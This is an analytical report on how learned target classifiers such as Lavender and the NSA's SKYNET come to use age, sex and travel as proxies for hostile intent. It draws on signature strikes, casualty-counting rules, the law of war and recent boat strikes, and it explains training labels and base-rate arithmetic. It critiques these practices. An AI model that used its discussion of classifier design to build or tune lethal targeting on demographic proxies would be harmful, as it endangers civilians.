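# How learned target classifiers come to rely on age, sex and movement as signs of hostile intent

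## What a target classifier does and what counts as a demographic proxy

A target classifier is a computer model that scores or labels people by how likely they are to be lawful targets, such as members of an armed group. Engineers build one from records of people whom an intelligence service already believes are fighters. The model learns what those people have in common and rates everyone else by how closely they resemble them. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system. Citing six Israeli intelligence officers, Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the Gaza war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Israeli military denies using artificial intelligence in this way.

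Most fighters in most wars are fairly young men. A 25-year-old man therefore resembles a fighter more closely than an old woman does, even when nothing is known about what either has done. Age, sex, or anything that reveals them becomes a demographic proxy when it replaces evidence about a person's conduct. Both the data and the mathematics give reasons to expect a target classifier to rely on such proxies, even if its makers never asked for that. People relied on them before the software existed. In signature strikes, American forces attacked people whose identities they did not know because those people's behaviour or traits fitted a pattern linked to fighters.

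Interest in these systems goes well beyond Israel. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes targeting software that ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. The United States uses AI to get information to commanders faster in its war against Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), though this doesn't necessarily involve scoring people.

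### From records to a list

A target classifier works from features, which are recorded facts about a person in a form that a computer can add up, such as the number of times a phone changed hands or whether an account belongs to a certain chat group. Fortune (2024), summarising the same investigation, listed photos, cellular information, communication patterns and social media connections as features for Lavender. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Israel's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, describes a very similar "target machine". Human Rights Watch drew examples from the book of features that could raise a person's score, such as social ties, sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

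The training data also needs labels, which mark people as fighters or non-fighters. Accounts differ on how this was done for Lavender. A post from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, calls the method supervised learning, in which the model learns from examples that engineers have labelled. Human Rights Watch points instead to a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI, which described "positive unlabeled learning". In that method, only the suspected militants carry a label. Everyone else is left unlabelled. Most of them are civilians, but an unknown number are undiscovered fighters, and the engineers have to estimate or assume how many. Human Rights Watch says that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is a harsh description of a standard technique, but the technique works best when the known cases are a fair sample of all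 the cases, and nobody can draw a fair sample of a clandestine organisation.

Training then fits the model to the labels. In the simplest kind of model, every feature has a weight, and a person's score is the weighted sum of their features, converted to a number in a fixed range. The computer scores the examples, compares the scores with the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this many times. A feature gains weight if it helps to reproduce the labels, whether or not it has anything to do with fighting.

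Once trained, the model can score people who were not in its training data. Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. A score of 80 can be read as an 80 per cent chance of being a fighter only if someone has checked that about 80 in every 100 people with that score are fighters.

Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a person counts as a suspect, before anyone goes on a list. Israeli officers reportedly set the threshold for Lavender, according to Human Rights Watch. Lowering it adds both fighters and civilians to the list, so the list's length depends as much on the commanders' choice as on the machine's scores.

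The last step is a human decision. One of Abraham's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that its directives oblige analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Officers may still rush their checks despite such directives. In the opinion piece *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that when approval takes seconds, we learn very little about who is dying or why from a human signature on each strike.

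### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a civilian whom the classifier marks as a fighter. Precision is the share of the people marked as fighters who are fighters. The base rate is the share of the whole population who are fighters. The three depend on one another.

Suppose a territory has a million adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters, a base rate of 2 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) A classifier marks 80 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks only 2 per cent of the civilians. It has then marked 16,000 fighters and, out of 980,000 civilians, 19,600 false positives. Precision is 16,000 divided by 35,600, or about 45 per cent. The model errs on one civilian in fifty, and still most of the people on its list are civilians. In general,

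precision = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate, t the share of fighters marked and f the share of civilians marked. Raise the base rate to 10 per cent, leave the model alone, and precision climbs to about 82 per cent. One way to raise the base rate is to look only at men of fighting age. Precision improves, though nobody has learned anything new about any of the men.

This arithmetic affects how to read the only performance figure in circulation. Abraham's sources spoke of "errors" in roughly 10 per cent of cases, and Ynetnews reported that the intelligence unit itself had arrived at 90 per cent accuracy by randomly sampling the system's predictions and checking them. Presumably the unit sampled people whom Lavender had marked, in which case the figure estimates precision, and a list of 37,000 would contain some 3,700 false positives. If the sample came from the whole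 population, 90 per cent would mean very little, because a model that never marked anyone in the invented territory would be right 98 per cent of the time. Either way, the figure depends on what the unit counted as correct. If a loose tie to Hamas was enough, some of the people counted as correctly marked were legally civilians.

### Whom the law allows an army to attack

International humanitarian law, the law of war, classifies people by their role in a conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets that law in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which does not bind states. In a war between states, an army may attack members of the enemy's armed forces. In a war against a non-state group, it may attack those members whose lasting job is to fight, prepare attacks or command them, which the ICRC calls a "continuous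 combat function". Everyone else is a civilian, and an army may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

Direct participation means a specific act that is likely to harm a party's military operations or protected people, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. Many people close to an armed group fall outside both categories. The ICRC regards recruiters, financiers and propagandists as civilians unless they also fight, and it regards former members who have returned to ordinary life as civilians too. Under its guidance, membership cannot depend on "abstract affiliation, family ties" or other criteria prone to error.

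In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. The US Law of War Manual once warned that this presumption might increase the danger to civilians, but the 2023 text tells commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective (Lieber Institute, *2023 DoD Manual Revision*). American doctrine still differs from the ICRC's on direct participation in hostilities (Krebsbach 2017, *Totality of the Circumstances*).

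In its statement, the IDF counts as lawful targets both people identified as members of an organised armed group and people who directly participate in hostilities. It leaves out the ICRC's condition that a member have a combat function. The difference is large for a classifier, because more people are affiliated with Hamas than fight for it. A model trained to find affiliates could do so very accurately and still list many people whom the ICRC would call civilians.

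### What an analyst can see

None of these legal categories mentions age or sex. Both serve as proxies because the legal criteria are so hard to observe. Armed groups seldom issue identity cards, and many of their members wear no uniform. Some people farm during the day and fight at night. Hostile intent, a readiness to attack that has not yet led to an attack, is even harder to observe because it exists only in a person's mind.

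Conduct evidence is information about what a particular person did, such as firing a mortar or giving orders over a radio. The ICRC accepts repeated participation of this kind as a sign of a combat function, along with uniforms, distinctive signs and certain weapons. For most people in a surveilled population there is no conduct evidence, either because they have done nothing hostile or because nobody was watching. A system that must score everyone therefore has to use other information for these people.

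*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls these substitutes proxy indicators, meaning indirect measures used when no direct one is available. For example, a machine might take raised arms to mean surrender. SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo point out that where fighters wear no uniform, target profiles have to rely on assumptions about hostile behaviour. A designer might assume that prepaid phone cards indicate a fighter in a place where migrant workers use them all the time. Likewise, groups of armed men may be hunting or attending a festival.

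Movement has the same weakness. Human Rights Watch reads Sariel's book as suggesting that frequent changes of phone or address could count against a person. But the organization also notes that people in conflict zones may change numbers and devices in an emergency. Anyone who flees a bombardment also changes address. These changes are not acts of war, though they look like evidence of conduct because they are things a person has done.

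In this report, age or sex counts as a demographic proxy to the extent that the case for hostile intent depends on it. The test is to remove both, along with any information that reveals them, and see how much of the case remains. For example, an analyst with film of a man launching a rocket may also note that he is about thirty, but his age is not a proxy because the case against him would stand without it.

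### Four ways in for age and sex

A classifier can use age and sex most directly when its data include them as recorded columns, such as dates of birth and sex from a population register. The model can weight these columns like any other feature, and an engineer can find and delete them.

Age and sex can also enter as inferred attributes. Another program estimates them from a face, a figure in drone video, a voice or a pattern of phone use, and passes the estimate to the classifier. Lavender's reported inputs included photos and cellular information, which could have been used for such estimates, but no public source shows that anyone did so. Inference also adds errors, such as classifying a tall boy as a man.

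A proxy can also be a hidden pattern, in which other features jointly reveal age or sex even though nobody records or estimates either. Data on whom people call, when, from where and in whose company may together distinguish young men from everyone else quite well. SIPRI's report warns of such correlations within proxy indicators, which the designer did not intend. Deleting a recorded age or sex column does not remove them.

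The labels can also introduce a demographic proxy, before the model is even trained. If nearly all the example fighters are young men while the comparison group includes women, children and the old, then being a young man predicts the label. The problem is worse if someone labelled certain men as fighters partly because of their age and sex, since the model will then reproduce that judgement and score well for doing so. SIPRI's report describes a hypothetical system whose training data portray the enemy as groups of young men carrying weapons, and which then marks men who are hunting or firing into the air at a celebration. Labels can be wrong in other ways too. According to Fortune, Lavender's training data included some civil defence workers.

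All four routes can operate in one system at once, and they look alike from the outside because each produces high scores for young men.

### What the public record can support

No independent audit of a deployed target classifier is public. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without full access to the IDF's systems. Human Rights Watch likewise says it is impossible to know fully which data points Lavender uses.

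The IDF says it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one, and that the "system" in the reports is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. But in the 2023 presentation, its own officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said it was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation is the strongest single piece of evidence because it came from inside the military and before the war. It establishes that Unit 8200 had the technique. Accounts of how officers used it after October 2023 rest mostly on anonymous testimony, and nothing public shows what weight, if any, the model gave to age or sex.

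So the case has to rest largely on what officers and governments have said about their targeting, the arithmetic of rare classes and weak evidence, and experiments on classifiers in fields such as medicine and policing, where researchers can examine the model directly. Those experiments can show how a model built in this way tends to behave, but they cannot establish what Lavender did.

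## Signature strikes: how people used age, sex and behaviour to stand for hostility

Years before anyone reported on Lavender, American officials were targeting people who seemed to fit a pattern. In the drone campaign against Al Qaeda and its allies, they carried out these "signature strikes" against people they could see on a screen but couldn't name. They also carried out "personality strikes" against particular people whose names they knew.

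When a suspect was named, officials could debate whether his biography justified a strike. *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012), a New York Times article that drew on interviews with three dozen of the president's current and former advisers, described a regular video conference in which more than 100 security officials reviewed the biographies of suspects in Yemen and Somalia. Approving a name could take five or six sessions. One participant asked what a "Qaeda facilitator" was, and whether a man who opened a gate for somebody to drive through would count as one. In a signature strike, officials had no biography to examine, so they asked whether the man fitted a pattern, and the answer depended on how loosely they had defined it.

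The criteria for signature strikes were loose from early on. Zenko, in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* for the Council on Foreign Relations, dates the practice in Pakistan to early 2008. Until then, operators had to confirm the identity of a suspected militant leader before they attacked. Afterwards they could hit a convoy that looked like one carrying Al Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, provided they thought the risk to civilians was low. That summer President Bush lowered the threshold again, to what one of his officials called a "reasonable man" standard: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." When Obama took over, the CIA's deputy director told him that the agency could see a lot of military-age males linked to terrorist activity without necessarily knowing who they were. Obama said this was not good enough, but he let the practice continue in Pakistan.

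Signature strikes soon made up most of the campaign, according to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whose abstract appears in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*. Heller cites a Reuters report that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were senior enough for their identities to have been known beforehand. He also cites an American official who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes had.

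The official's figure is a serious point in favour of signatures. If it is right, patterns led the CIA to people it wanted even when it did not know they were there. But the figure counts only hits, and nobody can work out the method's precision without knowing how many other people died in the same strikes. Strikes based on a pattern loose enough to cover every man in a district would also hit plenty of wanted terrorists.

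Some State Department officials thought the CIA's patterns were too loose. One of them told Becker and Shane their joke that the agency would see "three guys doing jumping jacks" and conclude that it had found a training camp. Men loading fertiliser onto a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers. After a strike in Yemen in December 2009 killed two neighbouring families along with its target, Obama refused to allow signature strikes there. Within about two years, he had let the Pentagon attack unnamed suspects in Yemen under a new label, Terrorist Attack Disruption Strikes. Officials said that the criteria were tighter and required evidence of a threat to the United States, but Zenko wrote that the only known change was the name.

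### The counting rule and its denial

The same New York Times article, citing several administration officials, reported that the government in effect counted any man of military age who died in a strike zone as a combatant, unless explicit intelligence later proved him innocent. This reversed the legal presumption of civilian status, but only for men. It is also hard to see who would have gathered the intelligence needed to clear a man. That would have required identifying him, but many of the strikes took place in remote areas and the CIA often did not know the names of the dead.

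Officials defended the rule as simple logic, arguing that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior Al Qaeda operative, were "probably up to no good". One said that Al Qaeda was insular and paranoid, and that innocent neighbours did not hitch rides to the border on trucks full of guns and bombs. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, had said in 2011 that the strikes had not killed a single non-combatant in a year, and a senior official put the number of civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama in single digits. Three former senior intelligence officials told the reporters that they did not believe the number could be so low. One serving official complained, "They count the corpses and they’re not really sure who they are." If both men were using the rule the officials defended, we can learn little from their figures about who died, because hardly any men would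 have been counted as civilians.

The administration did not rebut the story at the time. In ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama’s Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*, an anonymous official said it was "not wrong", but gave a narrower example. If the government knows that someone in a home is building explosives or plotting an attack, officials assume that a group of fighting-age males there are all involved. Being in such a home is much better evidence of hostility than being in a "strike zone", which could be any place a missile lands. The public record doesn't show which version officials applied, or whether the rule covered every covert strike or only the CIA's.

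Strictly, the rule governed how the dead were counted, not who could be attacked. Gabor Rona, then legal director of Human Rights First, told ProPublica that it amounted to making people targetable for being a certain age in a certain place, a stronger claim than had been reported. Still, the count could affect later decisions. Obama had told the CIA that he wanted to decide personally on any strike for which it lacked "near certainty" of killing no civilians. An agency that records nearly all dead men as combatants will find that its past strikes killed almost no civilians, which will make it easier to reach near certainty about the next one.

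The administration denied this a year later, in a footnote to a White House fact sheet, *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force* (May 2013). It said that males of military age may be non-combatants, and that it was "not the case that all military-aged males in the vicinity of a target" counted as combatants. ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, repeated both statements in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) and its *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017).

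Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths from air strikes, thought in 2013 that the footnote might mark "a major sea-change", but it might also have changed nothing. The Times had reported that officials counted men as combatants unless intelligence cleared them afterwards. The government denied a stricter rule, that every man counted without exception, so its denial could have been true even if it kept the rule the Times had described.

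In its 2016 statement, ODNI said that its figure for non-combatant deaths included people whom there was too little evidence to call combatants, the opposite of the default described in the Times. To decide whether someone belonged to an armed group, analysts might look at whether he did the work of a soldier, gave or carried out orders, or had done things that showed real integration into the group. Age and sex are not among these examples. If analysts worked this way, they were using evidence of conduct. But ODNI published no individual cases, so outsiders can't check how often analysts had such evidence for the men they classed as combatants. The initial judgement was also not independent, because under the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), the department that nominated a target was the first to determine whether it was lawful.

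ODNI counted between 2,372 and 2,581 dead combatants and between 64 and 116 dead non-combatants from 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and the end of 2015. Non-governmental estimates of possible non-combatant deaths were much higher, ranging from over 200 to slightly over 900. ODNI attributed the difference to its better intelligence and to militant propaganda in the local press.

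In *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, Shoker (2018) attributes the gap between government and independent counts of civilian deaths largely to who counts as a civilian. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted everyone who did not bear arms as a civilian. It recorded at least 2,753 deaths, including between 380 and 801 civilians. The government recorded at least 2,436 deaths, a total Shoker considers strikingly similar to the Bureau's. But at the low end, the Bureau counted 317 more deaths than the government and 316 more civilians, so its extra civilians could be people the government never counted at all. Subtracting one minimum from the other can't settle the matter, because the two sources need not describe the same deaths. Reports that the US counted military-age men as combatants therefore rest on what officials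 said, and these statistics don't independently prove them.

### From a category of risk to a category of guilt

The phrase "military-age male" is much older than the drone campaign. Shoker explains that it alludes to the draft, and that Americans use it for all men and boys aged 16 and over, including civilians. Zenko notes that military doctrine does not define it. In unsecured parts of Afghanistan, soldiers could require "fighting-age males", which there meant those aged 15 to 70, to undergo a biometric scan, which records features such as fingerprints. Such a broad category can indicate who might be able to fight, but not who does.

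Treating men as a higher-risk group makes some sense. If most fighters are men, a patrol that has time to search only a few people will find more fighters by searching men, and an innocent man who is searched loses a few minutes. Soldiers turn the same average into a judgement of guilt when they take it as proof that a particular man is a fighter, or make him prove that he isn't. The two uses rely on the same statistics but differ in whom a mistake harms and how badly.

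Some American soldiers had already done this in Vietnam. Zenko quotes the memoir of Colin Powell, later Secretary of State, who served there in the 1960s and remembered the abbreviation MAM, for military-age male. When a helicopter crew saw a peasant in black pyjamas who looked at all suspicious, the pilot would circle and fire in front of him. If he moved, the crew took the movement as evidence of hostile intent and fired the next burst at him. The crew relied on two of the weak signs that matter for target classifiers. The man's age and sex made him a possible target, and the crew then shot at him because he moved, although most people move when someone shoots at the ground in front of them.

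Shoker argues that both the Bush and Obama administrations organised military strategy around the category. Although it was never officially a synonym for combatant, it marked out men and boys for different treatment, and soldiers and analysts used it to decide where to look. Eventually, those counting casualties took a male body to be a combatant's. Shoker traces the assumptions about gender back as far as Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who gave women civilian status because he thought them intellectually deficient. Because this kind of protection depends on presumed incapacity, men do not qualify for it however peacefully they live.

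A strike in Yemen in November 2002 shows how differently men and women were treated. American forces were following Abu Ali al-Harithi, a planner of the bombing of the warship USS Cole, as his group left a compound in two cars, with the men in one and the women in the other. An unnamed official said afterwards, "If the women hadn’t gotten into another car, we wouldn’t have fired." The missile killed al-Harithi, four Yemenis whom nobody had identified, and an American the CIA had not known was there. For al-Harithi it was a personality strike, because an analyst had recognised his voice on an intercepted call. Zenko calls it the first signature strike, a label that fits the four unknown men better. They may have been plotting with al-Harithi, but the government never presented evidence of it, and what it evidently knew when it fired was that they were men in his car.

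Later rules put a similar asymmetry in writing. In 2017 the Trump administration issued secret principles for strikes outside conventional war zones. According to *Trump’s secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*, a New York Times report reprinted by Gulf News, Biden administration officials who reviewed them found that the rules for certain countries often kept the standard of "near certainty" of no civilian casualties for women and children, but required only "reasonable certainty" for adult men. The reporter, Charlie Savage, explained that it is easier to be fairly sure that no women or children are present than to know whether an armed man is a terrorist or a farmer.

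That is true, and it explains the policy, but it doesn't quite justify it. The drone crew is less certain about the man because his age and sex don't show whether he is a combatant, and the rule allowed the crew to kill him with more doubt. Thomas Bossert, who helped produce the principles as Trump's counterterrorism adviser, said that American values and the law of armed conflict had informed them. The Biden administration replaced them with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. It restored the near-certainty standard for all non-combatants and required the president to approve an exception for any strike on someone other than an identified person on an approved list. Presidents could grant such exceptions in advance for a whole country.

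### Which signatures were lawful

Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, examined the legality of signature strikes under international law, a subject he wrote had received almost no scholarly attention. He also set out the argument in a lecture (UCLA International Institute, 2013). For each of the 14 or so signatures reported by then, Heller asked whether the behaviour would make a person a lawful target and whether the attackers had enough evidence that it took place. A strike is lawful only if it passes both tests.

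He thought two of the signatures could be lawful grounds for attack. Forces may attack unknown people who are transporting weapons, but not people who are merely armed, since nearly all men in Yemen are armed. They may also attack a known Al Qaeda compound, but if it serves mainly civilian purposes, they may do so only while someone is using it for military purposes.

In Heller's view, three signatures could never justify a strike: being a military-aged male in an area of known terrorist activity, "consorting" with known militants, and travelling by truck in a group of armed men through territory that Al Qaeda controls. The lecture report describes the fault as one of evidence, but the first signature, at least, has a more basic problem. A drone crew could be certain that a man is 25 and standing in a militant district and still know nothing that makes him a target. Heller's abstract says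 that some signatures violate the law's distinction between civilians and fighters "as a matter of law". Consorting is little better as a signature, because a militant's brother, landlord and grocer all consort with him without belonging to his group.

Heller did not settle whether "facilitating terrorist activity" was enough to make a person targetable. It could mean guiding an armed group, gathering military intelligence for it in enemy territory or bringing it ammunition during a fight, any of which would be enough. It could also mean recruiting, financing, spreading propaganda or giving fighters food and a bed, which would not. The official who asked about opening a gate had seen this ambiguity from inside the government. Because the government published neither its signatures nor its evidence, nobody outside it could tell which meaning it used.

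Heller also argued that even signatures that are lawful in principle are hard to confirm in practice. To establish that somebody belongs to an armed group, analysts generally have to follow him over time and combine drone footage with intercepted communications and reports from informants. But signature strikes mostly killed low-level and mid-level militants, who seldom attract that much attention, in places such as Pakistan's tribal areas, where Heller thought intercepts and informants were unlikely to be available. That left officials relying mainly on how people appeared in drone footage.

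Defenders of drone strikes have often justified the campaign as a whole. The Heritage Foundation's *Drone Strikes* argues that the United States has the authority to target terrorists under the laws of war and its inherent right of self-defence, and that on the public evidence it takes great care to target only combatants. Heller replies that self-defence can excuse the use of force on another state's territory, but that each person killed has a separate right to life, which the attacker needs a separate reason to override. I think this logic is plainly correct, because a government can be entitled to fight a war and still kill the wrong person in it.

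The defence that the inference is sound is stronger because it does concern individuals. The anonymous official who spoke to ProPublica said that if you are with people like these, "they know you, they trust you", and there is a reason you are there. That is a reasonable inference about people in a remote house where someone is assembling bombs, but it is based on place and company, so it should hold for anyone in the house. A paranoid organisation that admits only people it trusts must also trust the women it admits, yet the official applied the assumption to "fighting age males". The conclusion therefore depended partly on sex and age. It depends on them more as the inference is extended from the bomb factory to the village and then to the "area of known terrorist activity", because the trust argument gives it less support.

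### Boats on known routes

The United States has since used a similar method at sea. In September 2025 it began destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. A strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people and was the 73rd the military had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Another on 5 December brought the total to 74. The death toll is at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). Counts differ slightly between news agencies.

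Officials describe the boats in nearly the same way each time. US Southern Command, which runs the operation, called the latest target a "go-fast vessel operating along established narco-trafficking routes" and said that "confirmed intelligence" showed it was involved in the trade. Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) reported that the command offered no evidence that the boat carried drugs. After three strikes killed 14 men in October 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the vessels were known to intelligence, were on known trafficking routes and were carrying narcotics, according to The Spokesman-Review. A fast boat on a familiar route is a signature. The intelligence might include something much more specific, such as an informant's account of the loading, but the public has not seen it.

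Officials seem to have known rather little about the people on board. They acknowledged to lawmakers that they did not know the names of the dead or the boats' exact destinations, and did not have the documentation to prosecute the people they targeted, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The targets' actions had fitted the intelligence picture of "terrorist" activity, so the military recorded them as "enemy KIA", or killed in action. CNN compared the method with the earlier signature strikes. The military treated movement, together with whatever secret intelligence it had, as the sign of hostility. Nothing public shows that anyone selected a boat because of the age or sex of its crew.

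The government argues that the United States is in an "armed conflict" and that the boats belong to designated terrorist organisations. Hegseth wrote that the traffickers had killed more Americans than Al Qaeda and that the military would treat them the same, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Airstrikes Destroy 4 Alleged Drug Boats, Kill 14*. One person familiar with a briefing asked CNN in what declared conflict these men could be enemies. The CNN report pointed out that American troops were routinely under fire during the drone campaign. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reported that doubts about legality remained after the November strike.

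Even if the armed conflict exists, smugglers may not meet the ICRC's tests for a lawful target. Moving drugs for sale looks more like financing than fighting, and Heller listed financing among the activities that do not make a person a target. If no armed conflict exists, human rights law applies, which in Heller's analysis forbids most of the signature strikes that the law of war would allow. Either way, proof of cocaine on the boat would show that the crew were smugglers, but the government would still have to show that it may lawfully kill them.

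### What a model would inherit

None of these practices required machine learning. People wrote the signatures, decided which men fitted them and classified the dead, and other people could object. State Department officials complained that the criteria were lax, and Heller could reject three signatures from a list. A trained model would contain no such list. It might give weight to the same facts about a person, spread over hundreds of features, without anyone having written down that a man in a truck in a certain valley counts as an enemy.

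Records from these campaigns would be poor training data. Suppose a missile kills seven men in a truck, and intelligence has identified two of them as fighters. Under the counting rule that the Times described, all seven are recorded as combatants. An engineer who trains a model on that record gets seven positive labels, five of which reflect only that the dead were men of a certain age in a certain place. The model that fits those labels best will have learned the counting rule. Few of the people labelled as fighters would be women, partly because most fighters are men and partly because officials held fire when women were in the car.

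A classifier trained on the boat records would similarly learn to rely on movement. If analysts label crews as enemies because their boats were fast and on a known route, speed and route will predict that label very well, whatever the boats were carrying.

No public evidence shows that any military has trained a target classifier on American strike records, but the pressure to automate analysts' work is well documented. Shoker reports that the US Air Force collected about 24 years' worth of drone video in 2009 alone, and that defence planners came to see the human analyst as the bottleneck between spotting a target and attacking it. A model meant to relieve that bottleneck has to learn what a fighter looks like from people's past decisions.

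## How the choice of training examples builds the proxy in

A target classifier learns whatever separates the known fighters in its training data from the other people in it. If the fighters are adult men who travel a lot and the others are a cross-section of the population, then age, sex and travel will separate the two groups very well, even if nobody intended that and the algorithm works perfectly.

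Enough is public about two programmes to show how the choice of training examples builds the proxy in. One is an American experiment, known from leaked slides, in finding Al Qaeda's messengers through their phone records. The other is Lavender, for which the evidence is mostly testimony from Israeli officers that the Israeli military disputes.

### Seven couriers and 100,000 strangers

*SKYNET* (2015) is a set of slides from the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The slides date from June 2012, and the news site The Intercept published them in 2015 after Edward Snowden leaked them. The agency's analysts were looking for couriers who carried messages for Al Qaeda's senior leaders. They had the phones of "a handful" of couriers and wanted to find other phones that "behave similarly".

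The positive examples were seven courier phones. The negative examples were 100,000 Pakistani phones drawn at random, on the assumption that none belonged to a courier. Couriers are so rare that this was probably almost true. But a random draw includes many people who seldom leave their own town, whereas couriers travel for work. According to one slide, the couriers' phones travelled more than typical Pakistani phones, judging by the number of different cell towers they had used.

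The analysts described each phone with 80 features taken from metadata, which records calls and locations but not what was said. To test a model, they hid one of the seven couriers, trained on the other six and the random phones, and checked how highly the model scored the hidden one. They repeated this for each courier. Their first method averaged the known couriers and looked for phones close to that average. It did badly, because it had to flag at least 20 per cent of the random phones to catch half the couriers.

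A random forest did much better. This method builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and combines their results. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. The forest could identify half the couriers while flagging only 0.18 per cent of the random phones. When the analysts added more positive examples, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent. They then ran their models on about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and nowhere else except possibly Afghanistan.

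| Positive examples | False alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | Out of 100,000 random phones | Out of 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven known couriers | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| The seven, plus phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

Press accounts often pair these numbers wrongly. *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup 2016, in Ars Technica) correctly gave 99,000 false alarms for the higher rate, but applied the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population of about 192 million and got 15,000. Martin Robbins (2016) repeated the 15,000 in a Guardian article attacking the Ars Technica piece. The model scored 55 million phones, so the lower rate implies 4,400 false alarms. That figure is rough because it rests on about eight phones. Another random sample might easily have produced four or fourteen, implying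 anything from about 2,000 to 8,000 false alarms.

Whether 4,400 false alarms is a lot depends on how many couriers there were. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, which is surely a generous estimate, the better model would find 500 of them among 4,900 flagged phones, a precision of about 10 per cent. If the seven couriers were the only ones, precision would be about 0.08 per cent.

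The computer scientist George Danezis told Grothoff and Porup that the agency would make fewer mistakes if it scored only people close to known suspects, because a larger share of them would be terrorists. He was right about the base rate, but a suspect's contacts may also travel and call much as the suspect does, in which case the false alarm rate among them would be higher than among random Pakistanis.

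### How "interesting" travel entered the labels

The extra positive examples came from the agency's own intelligence reports. The analysts searched for reports containing the word "courier", collected the mobile phone numbers, and kept only the phones with "interesting" travel patterns.

After that last step, an example had to show travel to count as positive. This excluded any courier who stayed in one city and received messages there. It could still include a phone that a report mentioned for some other reason, if the phone moved around enough. Training therefore rewarded the model for detecting travel, whatever else it learned.

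The filter made some sense, because a report about a courier may also contain the numbers of his relatives, his landlord and the informant, and the known couriers did travel more than most people. The extra examples also seemed to help. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with five before they were added and fewer than one expected by chance. But the new model did slightly worse on mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the hidden couriers come nearer the top of the list. It fell from about 1/10 to 1/14.

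The analysts believed they were "on the right track" because 21 of the top 500 phones were under surveillance. That is some evidence, but the other 479 were not under surveillance, and the 21 were not all couriers. According to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency. Surveillance was also not an independent test, since the NSA was already using travel to pick people out. In a second presentation, also titled *SKYNET*, the NSA asked who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month. If analysts had put people under surveillance because of their journeys, a model based on journeys would tend to select the same people.

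The analysts also reported discovering many unmonitored phones with "interesting travel patterns". They had used nearly the same words to describe how they chose the training examples, so the model's finding more phones like that is unsurprising.

### The journalist on the slide

The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide listed him as a member of Al Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and as an Al Jazeera employee. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and said that meeting key people in the region was a normal part of a journalist's job. The NSA declined to explain the label. Zaidan already had a terrorism watch list number, so the suspicion apparently did not begin with SKYNET.

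Grothoff and Porup presented Zaidan's score as a bizarre failure, but Robbins thought it was a success. The model was supposed to find people who travelled to see Al Qaeda members and carried messages from them. Zaidan did both, and bin Laden's tapes reached the public partly through him.

Robbins is right about the resemblance, which is why the score could not show that Zaidan belonged to Al Qaeda. A man carrying orders from bin Laden to his followers and a man carrying a tape from bin Laden to a television station may visit the same cities and call the same people, and the metadata would not record their reasons. An agency looking for leads might reasonably want to know about both men, but one choosing people to attack would have to tell them apart.

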